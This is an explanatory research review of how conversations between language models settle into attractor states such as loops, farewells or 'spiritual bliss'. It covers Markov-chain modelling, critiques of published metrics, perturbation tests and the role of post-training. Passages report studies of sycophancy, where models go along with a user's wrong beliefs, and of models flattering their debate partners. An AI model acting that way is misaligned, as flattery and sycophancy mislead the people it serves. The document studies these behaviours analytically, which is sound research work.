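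They proved that, under certain conditions, the probability of leaving such a region in one step is at most V × exp(−Δ/τ). Here V is the vocabulary size, τ is the temperature, and Δ is the minimum amount by which the current token's score exceeds that of any replacement that would leave the region. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a Δ of 20, the probability is at most about 1 in 16,000 at temperature 1 and about 1 in 8 trillion at temperature 0.5. BERT is not a chat model, so these figures don't carry over to conversations, but they show how a metastable state can look permanent in any experiment of practical length.

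### A three-state conversation

A researcher can describe a conversation as a small Markov chain by labeling each turn with one of a few states. Suppose the states are task work, meta-talk (discussing the conversation itself) and farewell. The table gives made-up probabilities for the next turn's state.

| Current turn | Next: working | Next: meta-talk | Next: farewell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
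| Meta-talk | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Farewell | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Let *w* be the average number of turns before a working conversation first reaches farewell, and *m* the average number from meta-talk. In either case one turn passes, and the conversation then continues from wherever it has moved:

*w* = 1 + 0.90*w* + 0.08*m*

*m* = 1 + 0.10*w* + 0.80*m*

The solution is *m* = 16.7 and *w* = 23.3. A conversation in farewell leaves with a probability of 0.02 per turn, so an average visit lasts 1/0.02 = 50 turns. In the long run, conversations must enter each state as often as they leave it, so 18% of turns are in working, 11% in meta-talk and 71% in farewell.

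Now suppose farewell is easier to leave, with probabilities of 0.05 for working, 0.05 for meta-talk and 0.90 for another farewell. The average time to reach farewell is still 23.3 turns, because the equations for *w* and *m* don't include the probabilities of leaving farewell. But an average visit now lasts 10 turns, and farewell's long-run share of turns falls to 33%.

In both chains, 74% of conversations reach farewell within 30 turns, so counting those conversations could not distinguish the chains. The share still in farewell at turn 30 does differ, at 60% for the first chain and 33% for the second. But a low share could also mean that conversations rarely reach farewell, so researchers need to measure entry and escape separately. Testing the claim about training also requires both measurements, because preference training could make an ending more common by making it easier to reach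 or harder to leave.

The simplest estimate of the escape rate is the number of exits divided by the number of turns spent in the state. If the true rate were 10% per turn, a conversation would have a 4% chance of staying for 30 further turns. At a rate of 2%, the chance would be 55%. The bliss dialogues that lasted at least 30 messages are therefore evidence against a state that is easy to leave, but compatible with one that conversations leave after 50 messages on average.

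### How strongly does past behaviour persist?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) fitted two-state Markov chains to real model output, where the state at each turn was whether or not the model showed a certain behaviour. They studied hallucination, refusal and sycophancy. They counted any wrong answer to a factual question as hallucination, and they counted it as sycophancy when the model went along with a user's doubts about a right answer or confidence in a wrong one.

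They tested three open models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on two datasets for each behaviour. For each combination of model and dataset, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns with greedy decoding. The user's questions came from the dataset and were ordered so that each resembled the one before. A program labelled the answers by matching words and phrases. In a manual check of 900 answers, 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

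The researchers measured persistence by adding the two probabilities of staying in the same state. A sum of 1 means that the previous turn makes no difference, and a sum of 2 means that the behaviour never changes. Subtracting 1 from the sum gives the difference between the probability of the behaviour after a turn that showed it and its probability after a turn that did not. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer, a difference of 57 percentage points.

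The table gives this difference, in percentage points, for three versions of the experiment. The first two columns are averages over the three models, and the last is for Llama only.

| Behaviour and dataset | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 12 | 1 | 3 |
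| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user right | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong | 14 | 6 | 13 |

The average difference was 31 points when similar questions were asked in a row, but only about 6 when the questions were shuffled. Simhi and colleagues conclude that past behaviour persists mainly when the conversation stays on one topic. A simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that similar questions tend to get similar answers. Even a model with no memory would refuse several times in a row if it received several dangerous requests in a row.

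The last column helps separate these explanations because it compares answers to the same question after different previous turns. The remaining differences, 3 to 20 points, are better estimates of the effect of history, though they come from one model. Llama also gave both kinds of answer to 9% to 33% of the questions that appeared more than once in the coherent conversations. Since greedy decoding should give the same answer in the same context, something earlier in those conversations must have changed the answer.

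GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed similar persistence on hallucination and sycophancy, but on one sycophancy dataset the sum for Opus was 0.99, which indicates no persistence.

Even the strongest persistence in this study falls well short of an attractor. In the fitted chain for SORRY-Bench, an average run of refusals lasts 10 turns and an average run of answers lasts 3. The effect of one turn is multiplied by 0.57 with each further turn, so after five turns it is about 6 percentage points. The user also asked a new question every turn, whereas in self-play the model's own output determines what comes next. All five models had finished post-training, so the results can't show which training stage caused the persistence.

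### Is the model "geometrically trapped"?

The same researchers looked for a cause inside the three open models. They recorded the hidden states at the first token of each answer, averaged them separately for turns with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal but only 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination.

Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with stronger persistence, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean that both measures ranked the combinations identically). When a model switched behaviour, its hidden state usually rotated by less than the full angle. Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap", in which the gap between the two regions keeps the model in its current behaviour.

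They acknowledge that they have not shown causation. Much of the correlation may come from differences between the three behaviours, since refusal is high on both measures and hallucination is low on both. The shuffled conversations are also evidence against the trap, because shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence but hardly changed the angles. A wide gap between the two regions is therefore not enough to keep a model in one of them.

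### When broad states fail

Khona and Fiete's condition that a coarse description should be enough to predict what happens next is essentially the Markov assumption. Broad states often fail it because they group situations that lead to different next turns. For example, a first goodbye and a fortieth goodbye both count as "farewell", but repetition makes further repetition more likely, so the conversation is probably less likely to move on after the fortieth.

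Suppose that half of all farewells are casual and have a 50% chance of ending each turn, while the other half are stuck and have a 1% chance. Casual farewells last 2 turns on average and stuck ones 100, so the overall average is 51 turns. A chain with a single farewell state, fitted to these farewells, would have an exit rate of about 2% per turn, almost the same as in the first three-state example. It would get the average length right but predict that 2% of farewells end after one turn, when about a quarter do. It would also predict that a farewell that has already lasted ten turns will last another 51 on average, when the true figure is about 100.

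Good predictions for a large group of conversations can hide this problem. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a decision for ten rounds. They fitted a chain with two states, agreement and disagreement, to conversations from three models and five datasets. The chain predicted the share of conversations in agreement at each round with an average error of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 when assuming a constant share. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) used a chain to predict accuracy after ten turns of repeated questioning, with errors of 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

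These predictions of averages are accurate, but very different conversations can produce the same average. If agreement levels off at 60%, there may be two attractors, with 60% of the pairs agreeing permanently and the rest never agreeing. There may also be no attractors, with every pair continually switching between agreement and disagreement and agreeing 60% of the time.

### Testing and repairing the chain

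The most direct test is whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the prediction of the next. In the example with casual and stuck farewells, a conversation in the farewell state has about a 26% chance of leaving it if the previous state was something else, but only about a 1.5% chance if the previous state was also farewell. A chain that uses only the current state can't represent this difference.

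A chain that uses both the current and previous states always fits the data at least slightly better than one that uses only the current state, so the comparison needs a penalty for extra parameters. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits chains to the runs of AI agents, uses the Akaike information criterion. For three states, the smaller chain has 6 free probabilities and the larger has 18. The larger chain is better by this criterion only if its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the observed sequences, is higher by more than 12.

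In the debates between copies, taking the state before last into account reduced the average error only from 7.1 to 6.3 points. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, the previous turn mattered most, but behaviour two and three turns back had a small effect. A chain with one turn of memory was a reasonable approximation in both studies.

Another test compares the chain's predictions over two turns with the data. In the first three-state chain, a working conversation should be in farewell two turns later with probability 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4.6%. A very different figure in the data would mean that the states leave out something important. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applied both kinds of test to states inferred from reasoning models and found that one step of memory was usually enough.

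Another test is to move a conversation from farewell back to working. In a true Markov chain, it should then take 23.3 turns on average to reach farewell again, the same as a conversation with no earlier goodbyes. If it gets there much sooner, the earlier goodbyes still have an effect, and "working" is too broad a state.

Researchers can often repair a chain that fails by adding the missing information to its states. For example, they could split Farewell into early and late states, or have each state record the last two labels. In mixed-play, the state should include which model speaks next, because the two models have different transition probabilities. If the rates differ between topics or between early and late turns, researchers should divide the data before combining the counts, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends. They should then test the new chain on conversations not used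 to fit it.

Each repair needs more data. With the first set of probabilities, 100 conversations of 30 turns would contain only about 20 exits from the farewell state. Splitting that state in two could leave about ten exits to estimate each exit rate from, so longer conversations would be more useful than a more detailed chain.

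## How can researchers measure whether a conversation has settled?

To count how often conversations enter and leave a state, researchers need a way to tell which state a conversation is in. Reading transcripts works for a few dozen conversations. For larger numbers, researchers measure distances between texts, compress them, count repeated strings or have another model judge them. All these methods can give misleading results, and one prominent score for conversations between models would have passed its own test with almost any data.

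### Turning debates into points

Ko and Geiping used 20 debate topics, ranging from zoos to corporate tax. The system prompt placed both speakers in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and assigned one a belief in favor of the proposal and the other a belief against it. A neutral message opened each debate. Claude Opus 4.5 had 10 turns instead of 20 because of its cost.

As in the *Worldviews* dialogues, an embedding model turned each reply into 384 numbers, which work as coordinates. Replies about zoos would be near each other whichever model wrote them, so Ko and Geiping subtracted the average position of all replies on the same topic to measure how each reply differs from a typical one. They treated the last turn of each self-play debate as its endpoint and averaged the two roles, which gives each model 20 endpoints, one per topic.

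Different models' clouds occupied different regions, which Ko and Geiping call "attractor-like basins". They repeated some debates with three random seeds, and the runs ended in similar regions. A second embedding model produced broadly similar results.

### A score that always passes

Ko and Geiping measure how separate the clouds are by comparing each model with the nearest other model. The spread of a model's cloud is the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre. The basin score is the average squared distance between the model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by that spread. They interpret a score above 1 as showing that the other model is farther away than the first model's own spread, and all eight models score above 1.

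But this average distance already includes the spread of both clouds. Each endpoint is its cloud's centre plus a deviation, and the deviations in a cloud average to zero. When the squared distances are averaged over all pairs, the cross terms therefore cancel, leaving

average squared distance = D² + W(A) + W(B),

where D is the distance between the two centres. Dividing by W(A) gives

basin score = 1 + (D² + W(B)) / W(A).

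The second term can't be negative, so the score exceeds 1 unless the other model's endpoints all sit exactly on A's centre. For two identical clouds, D is 0 and the spreads are equal, so the score is 2. For example, if both models have endpoints at −1 and 1 on a line, the four squared distances are 0, 4, 4 and 0. Their average is 2 and W(A) is 1, which gives a score of 2.

It is fairer to compare each model's score with the score it would have if its centre coincided with its rival's. That score is 1 + W(B)/W(A), and the table lists it for each model, calculated from the published spreads. The rival is GPT-4o mini for Gemini Flash and Gemini Flash for all the other models.

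| Model | Spread | Basin score | Score if centres coincided | F-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.07 | 4.08 | 2.99 | 4.10 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 1.52 | 2.14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 2.05 | 1.50 | 2.06 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.30 | 2.31 | 1.24 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.31 | 1.55 | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.37 | 1.50 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.38 | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus | 0.57 | 1.84 | 1.13 | 0.51 |

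Four models score below 2, the value for identical clouds. They can score this low because Gemini Flash's cloud is much tighter than theirs. All eight models score higher than they would if the centres coincided, so the centres are apart. Some of this distance could be chance, since each cloud has only 20 endpoints. But if the topics are independent, the squared distances for Grok and Nemotron are still about five times what chance would produce, and the ratio is higher for the others.

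### What the other diagnostics add

Ko and Geiping's appendix also reports a centroid score, which measures how far the rival's endpoints are from A's centre. The average squared distance is D² + W(B), so the centroid score equals the basin score minus 1 and adds no new evidence. Identical clouds of endpoints would score 1, and four models score below 1.

For each model, the F-ratio in the table divides the spread of the eight models' centres by the spread of that model's endpoints across topics. The ratio is below 1 for five models, which means their endpoints vary more between topics than the eight centres vary from each other. Ko and Geiping acknowledge that the ratio does not show uniformly tight clusters.

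Their two-dimensional plots look much tidier because they leave out most of the scatter within each model. The plots show only the two directions along which self-play replies vary most. By their own figures, these directions contain about 35% of the variation between models but only 3–10% of the variation within each model.

Two clouds can separate cleanly even when the ratio is low, because the spread adds up over 384 directions while the gap between their centres lies along one. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on final replies from some of the topics to identify which model wrote them, then test it on replies from the rest.

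In their conference abstract, Ko and Geiping make a stronger claim, that the regions are "specific to each model rather than to the topic". Subtracting the topic averages makes this comparison unfair, because it removes most of what the topics could have contributed. The silhouette score, for example, measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.066 when points are grouped by model and −0.032 when they are grouped by topic. After the subtraction, a score near or below zero for topics was almost inevitable, and even the score for models is weak. The same analysis without the subtraction would be a fairer test.

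If the topics count as different starting points, an attractor should bring the conversations closer together. The spread across topics shrank between the first turn and the last for three models but grew for the other five, including by 31% for GPT-4.1 nano and 159% for Opus.

Six of the eight models in this comparison have exactly the same spread at turn 1, 0.3132, which is very unlikely for replies that they wrote separately. Turn 1 is probably the opening message that all of them received. If so, the trajectories start in the same region partly because of that shared message, and even a model with a constant style would seem to move away from it. The gradual separation over later turns is better evidence of movement.

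### How models pull on each other

Ko and Geiping use the self-play endpoints as reference points for mixed-play. Suppose that on one topic the endpoints of models A and B are 10 units apart. When A debates B, A ends 4 units along the line from its own endpoint to B's and 8 units off that line. Its partnerward pull is 0.4 and its off-axis drift is 0.8. If B's pull toward A is only 0.1, A's dominance over B is 0.1 − 0.4, or −0.3, so B influences A more than A influences B. Contraction is the percentage by which the two models end up closer together than their self-play endpoints are.

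Contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairings. It ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok with Gemini Flash, which ended slightly farther apart than they started. Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners, with an average pull of 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.665. But nano's only partner was GPT-4o mini, so its figure may reflect that pairing more than nano itself. Haiku clearly dominated four of its five partners, but the 95% interval for its dominance over the fifth, Qwen, includes zero.

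The pull score is also biased upward. If A's self-play endpoint happens to fall unusually far from B's, a second run will probably fall closer, and the method counts this as pull even if B had no effect. With no influence at all, the expected pull is roughly

V(A) / (V(A) + V(B) + D²),

where V is how much a model's self-play endpoint varies between runs on the same topic and D is the distance between the two models' average endpoints. Two identical models that never influenced each other would both score about one half. A model with more variable endings would also appear easier to pull. Scoring a second self-play run as if it were a mixed-play run would show how large the bias is.

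Ko and Geiping ran a control for off-axis drift by replacing each mixed-play endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint on another topic. The drift was 0.817 in the real data and 0.752 in the control, so most of the measured drift reflects ordinary variation between topics.

Contraction doesn't have the same bias, but it compares two mixed-play endpoints from one conversation with self-play endpoints from two. Speakers in the same conversation tend to end up on the same sub-topic, which would bring their last replies closer together even if neither adopted the other's habits. The results also depend on the method of averaging. When Ko and Geiping averaged the endpoints over topics before comparing them, contraction rose to 44.0% and the direction of dominance reversed in 7 of the 17 pairings.

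The evidence from conversational traits is easier to interpret. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored every turn from 0 to 1 for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary (comments on the conversation itself). Haiku's partners scored 0.15 higher on average for meta-commentary than they did in self-play. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two models had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began analysing the conversation too. Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Qwen made their partners more flattering.

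### A settled state or a writing style?

Separate endpoints could reflect only different writing styles. If two people each wrote replies on the same 20 topics, an embedding model could probably tell their last replies apart, even though neither had converged on anything. Subtracting the topic average makes the difference in style stand out more. Embeddings can also miss disagreement. Grok's two copies ended close together in embedding space while still holding opposite positions in the debate.

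The trait scores do change over time. Haiku's meta-commentary score rose from 0.07 in the first three turns to 0.48 in the last three. Across all conversations, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. A constant style can't explain these changes, but some of them might happen in any long discussion, including one between people. A difference between early and late turns also doesn't show that the change has stopped.

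Other measures suggest that the debates had not fully settled. Consecutive turns shared more and more wording but did not become more similar in meaning, and the conversations were still moving away from their opening topic. These results are compatible with an attractor in tone or format, but much less so with one in subject matter.

Researchers could separate the two explanations with three further tests. First, they could have a single outside model rewrite all the final replies in the same plain style before embedding them. If the clouds then merge, the differences between them were mostly style. Second, they could track a model's replies from its first one onward and check whether their position moves and then levels off. Third, they could take a settled conversation between two copies of one model and have two copies of a different model continue it. A difference in style should appear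 in the first new message, while movement toward an attractor would more likely take several turns, although a very strong attractor could look the same as a style.

### Classifying the shape of a trajectory

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, classifies whole trajectories instead of endpoints. A contractive loop eventually stays in one cluster of similar texts, an oscillatory loop keeps moving among a few clusters, and an exploratory loop never settles. A cluster is an unbroken stretch of the trajectory in which each text resembles the one before it and all of them lie within a chosen radius of their centre. The definition allows brief exceptions.

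The experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model, one starting sentence about music and two prompts, each run for 50 steps. One prompt was to make the sentence more fluent while keeping its exact meaning, and the loop was contractive. The other was to summarise the text and negate its main idea, and the loop was exploratory. The instructions largely explain both results, so the experiment fails the test of independence from the prompt.

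The number of clusters also depended on the radius. The same rewriting run had five clusters at a radius of 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3. Tacheny regards this as one attractor seen at different resolutions, which is reasonable when a sentence keeps its meaning through the rewrites. For a conversation, though, the choice of radius could decide whether it counts as settled or still moving between temporary states.

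Tacheny observed no oscillation, but the method would miss the simplest kind, in which a loop alternates between two very different texts. Each text is unlike the one before, so no cluster forms and the method classifies the loop as exploratory. Comparing each text with the one two steps earlier, as in the paraphrasing experiments, would detect the alternation.

A forum post on DeepSeek-V3 used clusters in another way. It gave the model 1,000 long conversations from a public dataset and asked after each one which part of the model felt "most alive". Several methods sorted the answers into five clusters, and a simple classifier could predict the cluster from the conversation with accuracy about halfway between chance and perfect. However, the clusters partly reflected the topics of the conversations. For example, about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one cluster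 was "sensual / embodied". Each conversation also produced only one answer, so the clusters don't show whether DeepSeek-V3 would have stayed in any of these states or moved toward them by itself.

### Compression, repeated strings and AI judges

Compression programs shorten a file by storing repeated passages once, so a repetitive conversation shrinks more. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* compressed all of its transcript files. The file for Trinity Large shrank 57-fold, which fits its word-for-word loops. Files for most leading companies' models shrank 9- to 15-fold, and those for conversations between two different models shrank only 3- to 4-fold.

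The ratio is easy to calculate and needs no judge, but it is hard to compare across files because it depends on the amount and format of the text in each one. Four files labelled with the same Olmo checkpoint range from 17 to 54, though the set-up may have varied between them. The ratio also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of ending. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both score about 11, although GPT-5.2 builds protocols and Claude Opus 4.6 tends to get stuck on goodbyes.

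Counting repeated strings shows how long a verbatim loop lasts, but it misses conversations that keep returning to one idea in new words. Reasoning models did this before their loops became verbatim.

AI judges can recognise a settled conversation, but only if their instructions include a category for it. The phase scale used by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, for example, had no category for Grok's endless flood lawsuit. A judge may also share the habits of the models it is judging. Researchers can limit both problems by adding an "other" category and comparing a sample of the judge's labels with those of people who don't know which model wrote the text.

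### Disturbing a loop

None of these instruments tests whether a conversation returns to its earlier state after a disturbance. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) reports such a test on text-generation loops. GPT-4o-mini continued a text over 30 steps, and Kaplanski inserted 5 to 400 tokens at a set step. He then compared the cluster where the run ended with the cluster where an undisturbed run from the same prompt ended.

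The undisturbed runs were a necessary baseline, because two of them from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time from random sampling alone. Inserting late text from another run, which reads like a natural continuation, raised the rate to at most 67%, so the disturbance itself accounted for at most 32 percentage points. Off-topic text made no clear difference.

Whether the effect lasted depended on how much of the history the model could see. In the standard set-up, it saw only the latest 12,000 characters. After a 400-token insertion, 36% of runs left their cluster immediately and were still outside it at the end, but only about 16% ended in the cluster they had first moved to. When the model could see the whole history, about half of the runs left permanently after a 400-token insertion, and 75–80% did after a 1,500-token insertion.

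After a disturbance, a conversation may return to its old state because the disturbance has dropped out of the context. If the model sees the full history, the conversation may fail to return because the model can still copy the inserted text. To separate the model's own tendency from the influence of earlier text, researchers would need to test with both truncated and full histories, and also remove the settled turns from before the disturbance.

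Kaplanski also ran the loops for too few steps at first. At step 30, 51% of runs given 1,500 tokens were still in their new cluster, compared with 32% of those given 2,000, which looked like a difference between attractors. After another 50 steps, the figures were 53% and 46%, and the gap was no longer clear.

The effect of inserting text is harder to interpret in loops that keep only the latest output. If the inserted text replaces that output, it becomes the whole state, so the loop has moved by definition. When Kaplanski instead showed the model the text for one step without making it the new state, switching fell from nearly 100% to between 12% and 32%. The same problem would affect transmission chains like those in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, where text passes from one model to the next.

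Kaplanski also proposes four criteria for calling a loop attractor-like:

1. A classifier can predict the final cluster from the state just before the end at least 70% of the time.
2. The loop returns to earlier states, or stays in one, clearly more than a baseline such as the same steps in random order.
3. At least two of three embedding models agree on whether its rate of return is high, medium or low.
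4. It shows contraction, a two-step cycle, collapse into very little variety, or a tendency to come back after leaving.

A loop has to meet three of the four criteria, so it could qualify without meeting the fourth. The shuffled baseline is especially useful for testing whether an apparent loop is just the model's consistent style, because putting the turns in random order changes little if the model writes the same way throughout. But none of the four criteria requires different openings to lead to the same ending, so they can supplement the tests of convergence and return but can't replace them.

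### A protocol for conversations

A convincing experiment would combine these methods in roughly the following order.

1. Choose openings that differ in subject, tone and purpose, and run each one many times. A commenter on the MATS post suggested adding a clinical prompt that simply describes the experiment.
2. Define the states before looking at the results. Use at least two different instruments, such as embeddings and a judge, and repeat the embedding analysis with another model.
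3. Let the conversations run for several times as long as they seem to need to settle. Compare the last quarter with the quarter before it, and record whether the models would have stopped if they could.
4. Compare the results with the same turns in random order and with long dialogues between people in a similar set-up. People also become more agreeable and say goodbye, so only a stronger or different pattern is specific to models.
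5. Disturb one copy of each settled conversation and leave another alone, then continue both for at least as long as the original took to settle. Record how many disturbed copies return and how soon.
6. Report the entry and escape rates of each state separately.

Readers' experiments show why the first and third steps matter. One commenter found that two copies of GPT-4o, given the MATS set-up, kept adding detail to plans for consulting stakeholders. But when one side was a mystical persona called Fi, the other side soon wrote lines like "Stillness is now the architecture", even though it had no persona description. A researcher who used only the first kind of opening would have missed the second state.

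Another commenter fed a 135-million-parameter model its own output for 100,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. With a context of 256 tokens, the text became almost completely predictable by token 15,000 and stayed that way. With a context of 128 tokens, predictability stayed at an intermediate level for about 45,000 tokens, and then the text became more repetitive. In a shorter run, that intermediate level would have looked permanent. These are informal reports about small or older models, but the experiments would take little compute to repeat.

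### How many conversations are enough?

If five of five conversations end the same way, the true rate could still be far below 100%, because the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 100%. The lower limit is the rate *p* at which five matches in a row would have a 2.5% probability, so *p*⁵ = 0.025 and *p* = 0.478. With 20 of 20 the lower limit is 83%, and 36 of 36 are needed to raise it above 90%.

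Comparing models or training stages requires even more data. If all five conversations from one checkpoint reach an ending and only two of five from another do, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. A researcher would need about 40 disturbed and 40 undisturbed conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of Kaplanski's strongest disturbance, which raised switching from 35% to 67%.

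These calculations assume that the conversations are independent. Thirty turns from one conversation count as one observation of where conversations end, and so do five runs from the same opening at temperature 0. The interval applies only to the kind of opening tested, however many conversations researchers run.

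## Does post-training create these attractors or only shape them?

Post-training doesn't seem to create the tendency to loop. Base models also fall into loops when they answer each other. In the one model family that researchers have tested stage by stage, the most rigid loops appeared before preference training and eased after it. The origin of the more distinctive endings, such as spiritual bliss, is less clear. No published experiment seems to have tested a base model and its chat version in the same kind of dialogue.

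### Olmo conversations at each stage

The MATS author repeated the self-play experiment on checkpoints from two lines of 32-billion-parameter Olmo models: Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think, with its written reasoning removed. Each checkpoint had only five conversations, one for each open invitation.

After 1,000 steps of SFT, the Think copies listed the things an assistant can do and added postscripts such as "No pressure!" and "I'm here for you!", each with more P's than the last. They then sent the same message back and forth. By step 6,000 they were writing fuller paragraphs about learning and creativity, but all five conversations ended up repeating the same two messages word for word. Copies of the Instruct line's SFT checkpoint behaved similarly, thanking each other for offers of help, and got stuck repeating themselves between turn 2 and turn 11.

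After DPO, the Instruct copies wrote a programming tutorial and a fantasy story about grass that brings back buried memories, and the author saw no clear attractor. In the Think line, conversations at early reinforcement learning checkpoints (steps 50 and 500) covered physics, gene editing and the glowing vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had turned into leaf emoji and lines such as "Just being. Together.", which the author calls "zen".

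In the released Think model, two of the five conversations ended that way, and one was still making progress on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. If the two checkpoints had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about half the time. Five conversations are enough to detect a change from all to almost none, but not to tell whether the zen state grows steadily during reinforcement learning.

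Olmo's reinforcement learning also covered general chat, so the zen exchanges could come from the kinds of replies a judge scored highly. In that case, something close to preference training would have produced them, even though they appeared after the preference-training stage.

### A crude check on the loops

The commenter who compressed the MATS transcripts included many Olmo files. A higher compression ratio means a more repetitive file. The table gives the ratios for three lines, with a range where there were several SFT files and a dash where there were none.

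| Line | SFT | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 32B | 20.4 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | 17.0–53.7 (13 files) | 15.9 | 17.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 21.7–56.9 (6 files) | – | – |

All 13 SFT files for the larger Think model are more repetitive than its DPO file. SFT is also more repetitive than DPO in OLMo 2, though the gap is smaller. The ratios do not fall further during reinforcement learning in the Think line, where three intermediate checkpoints score between 14.6 and 17.3.

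The DPO checkpoints looped less than the SFT ones, which is evidence against the simple claim that preference training causes loops. DPO probably reduced looping because, unlike SFT, it also trains a model away from worse replies. Raters presumably dislike a reply that repeats the previous message, so some of the rejected examples may have taught the model to avoid loops. Nobody has checked this against the Olmo preference data.

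A conversation can repeat fewer words and still be in an attractor. In one conversation between copies of the finished Instruct model, both copies kept saying goodbye with the same images of harbours, tides and guiding stars, slightly rearranged each time. They were arguably as stuck as in a verbatim loop.

Repetition in the Olmo conversations also does not track the variety of single replies. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO reduced this variety, though only slightly in the Think line, but the MATS conversations became less repetitive after DPO in both lines. Because the two studies used different model sizes, this casts doubt on a link between single-reply variety and repetition in conversations but does not rule it out.

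### When base models answer each other

The MATS author did not run the Olmo base model, so the experiment can't show whether the loops at SFT were already present in the base model. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) partly answer this question in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*. They connected two base models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, with no chat format, system prompt or instructions. Each model read the other's latest output and continued it with up to 50 tokens, at a temperature of 0.7.

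The researchers ran 50 conversations of 25 exchanges, each from a different opening sentence. The sentences came from Wikipedia, news, scientific papers, novels and GPT-4o, ten from each. They judged that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into a repetitive loop. One began with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops, and ended in a list: "I like to go to the local grocery store", then the pharmacy, the post office, the library and so on. Some of the other 15 jumped abruptly to computer code or lists of numbers.

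Loops in 35 of 50 runs give a 95% interval of about 55% to 82% for the true rate. The openings were far more varied than the MATS invitations, and the models had no post-training, so loops between models don't require preference training or even SFT. The set-up did make loops easy, since a model that sees only one short message has little to draw on except the phrase it has just received. Maiti and colleagues ran no chat models under the same conditions, so their rate can't be compared with the MATS results.

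*minimal prompt induction of self talk in base llms*, a forum post describing a much smaller pilot, points the same way. The pilot fed Llama 3 8B its own output in a loop. Given an empty prompt, the base model produced unstructured repetition, while the instruction-tuned version took on roles and goals. When the author added "You are a helpful assistant" to the base model's prompt, it repeated the sentence and later moved on to lines like "I will fire my entire staff." The author suggests that instruction tuning stabilises attractors already present in the base model. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because stray text from the command-line program contaminated the runs that compared the two versions, and the scoring used simple pattern matching.

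### How feedback could magnify a small bias

Astral Codex Ten argues that the bliss state is a slight bias magnified by feedback, and compares it with an experiment by Gene Kogan. Kogan had ChatGPT generate the next few seconds of a photo hundreds of times in a row, and the people in it gradually turned into crude caricatures of Black people. The post attributes this to a bias towards diversity that was too weak to notice in one image but built up because each new image started from the last.

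The post traces Claude's bias to the character that training produced. A model trained to be friendly, compassionate and curious plays the sort of person who has those traits, and so takes on that person's other interests too. The resulting character is "kind of a hippie", who will answer a question about flatworm genetics normally but drifts towards the topic of consciousness when there is nothing else to discuss.

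A simple model shows how much work the feedback can do. Let the strength of some trait, such as spiritual language, run from 0 to 1, and suppose that

next turn's level = *a* + *b* × present level.

Here *a* is what the model adds unprompted, and *b* is how much of the level in the previous message carries over. If the level stops changing at *x*, then *x* = *a* + *bx*, so *x* = *a*/(1 − *b*). Each conversation in the table starts at a level of 0.

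| *a* | *b* | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | Turn 30 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.00 | the ceiling |

Three of these conversations have identical first turns but end very differently. When *b* is above 1, the trait gets stronger with each turn and reaches its maximum at turn 12. A developer who tested only first replies would notice a change in *a* but miss a change in *b*.

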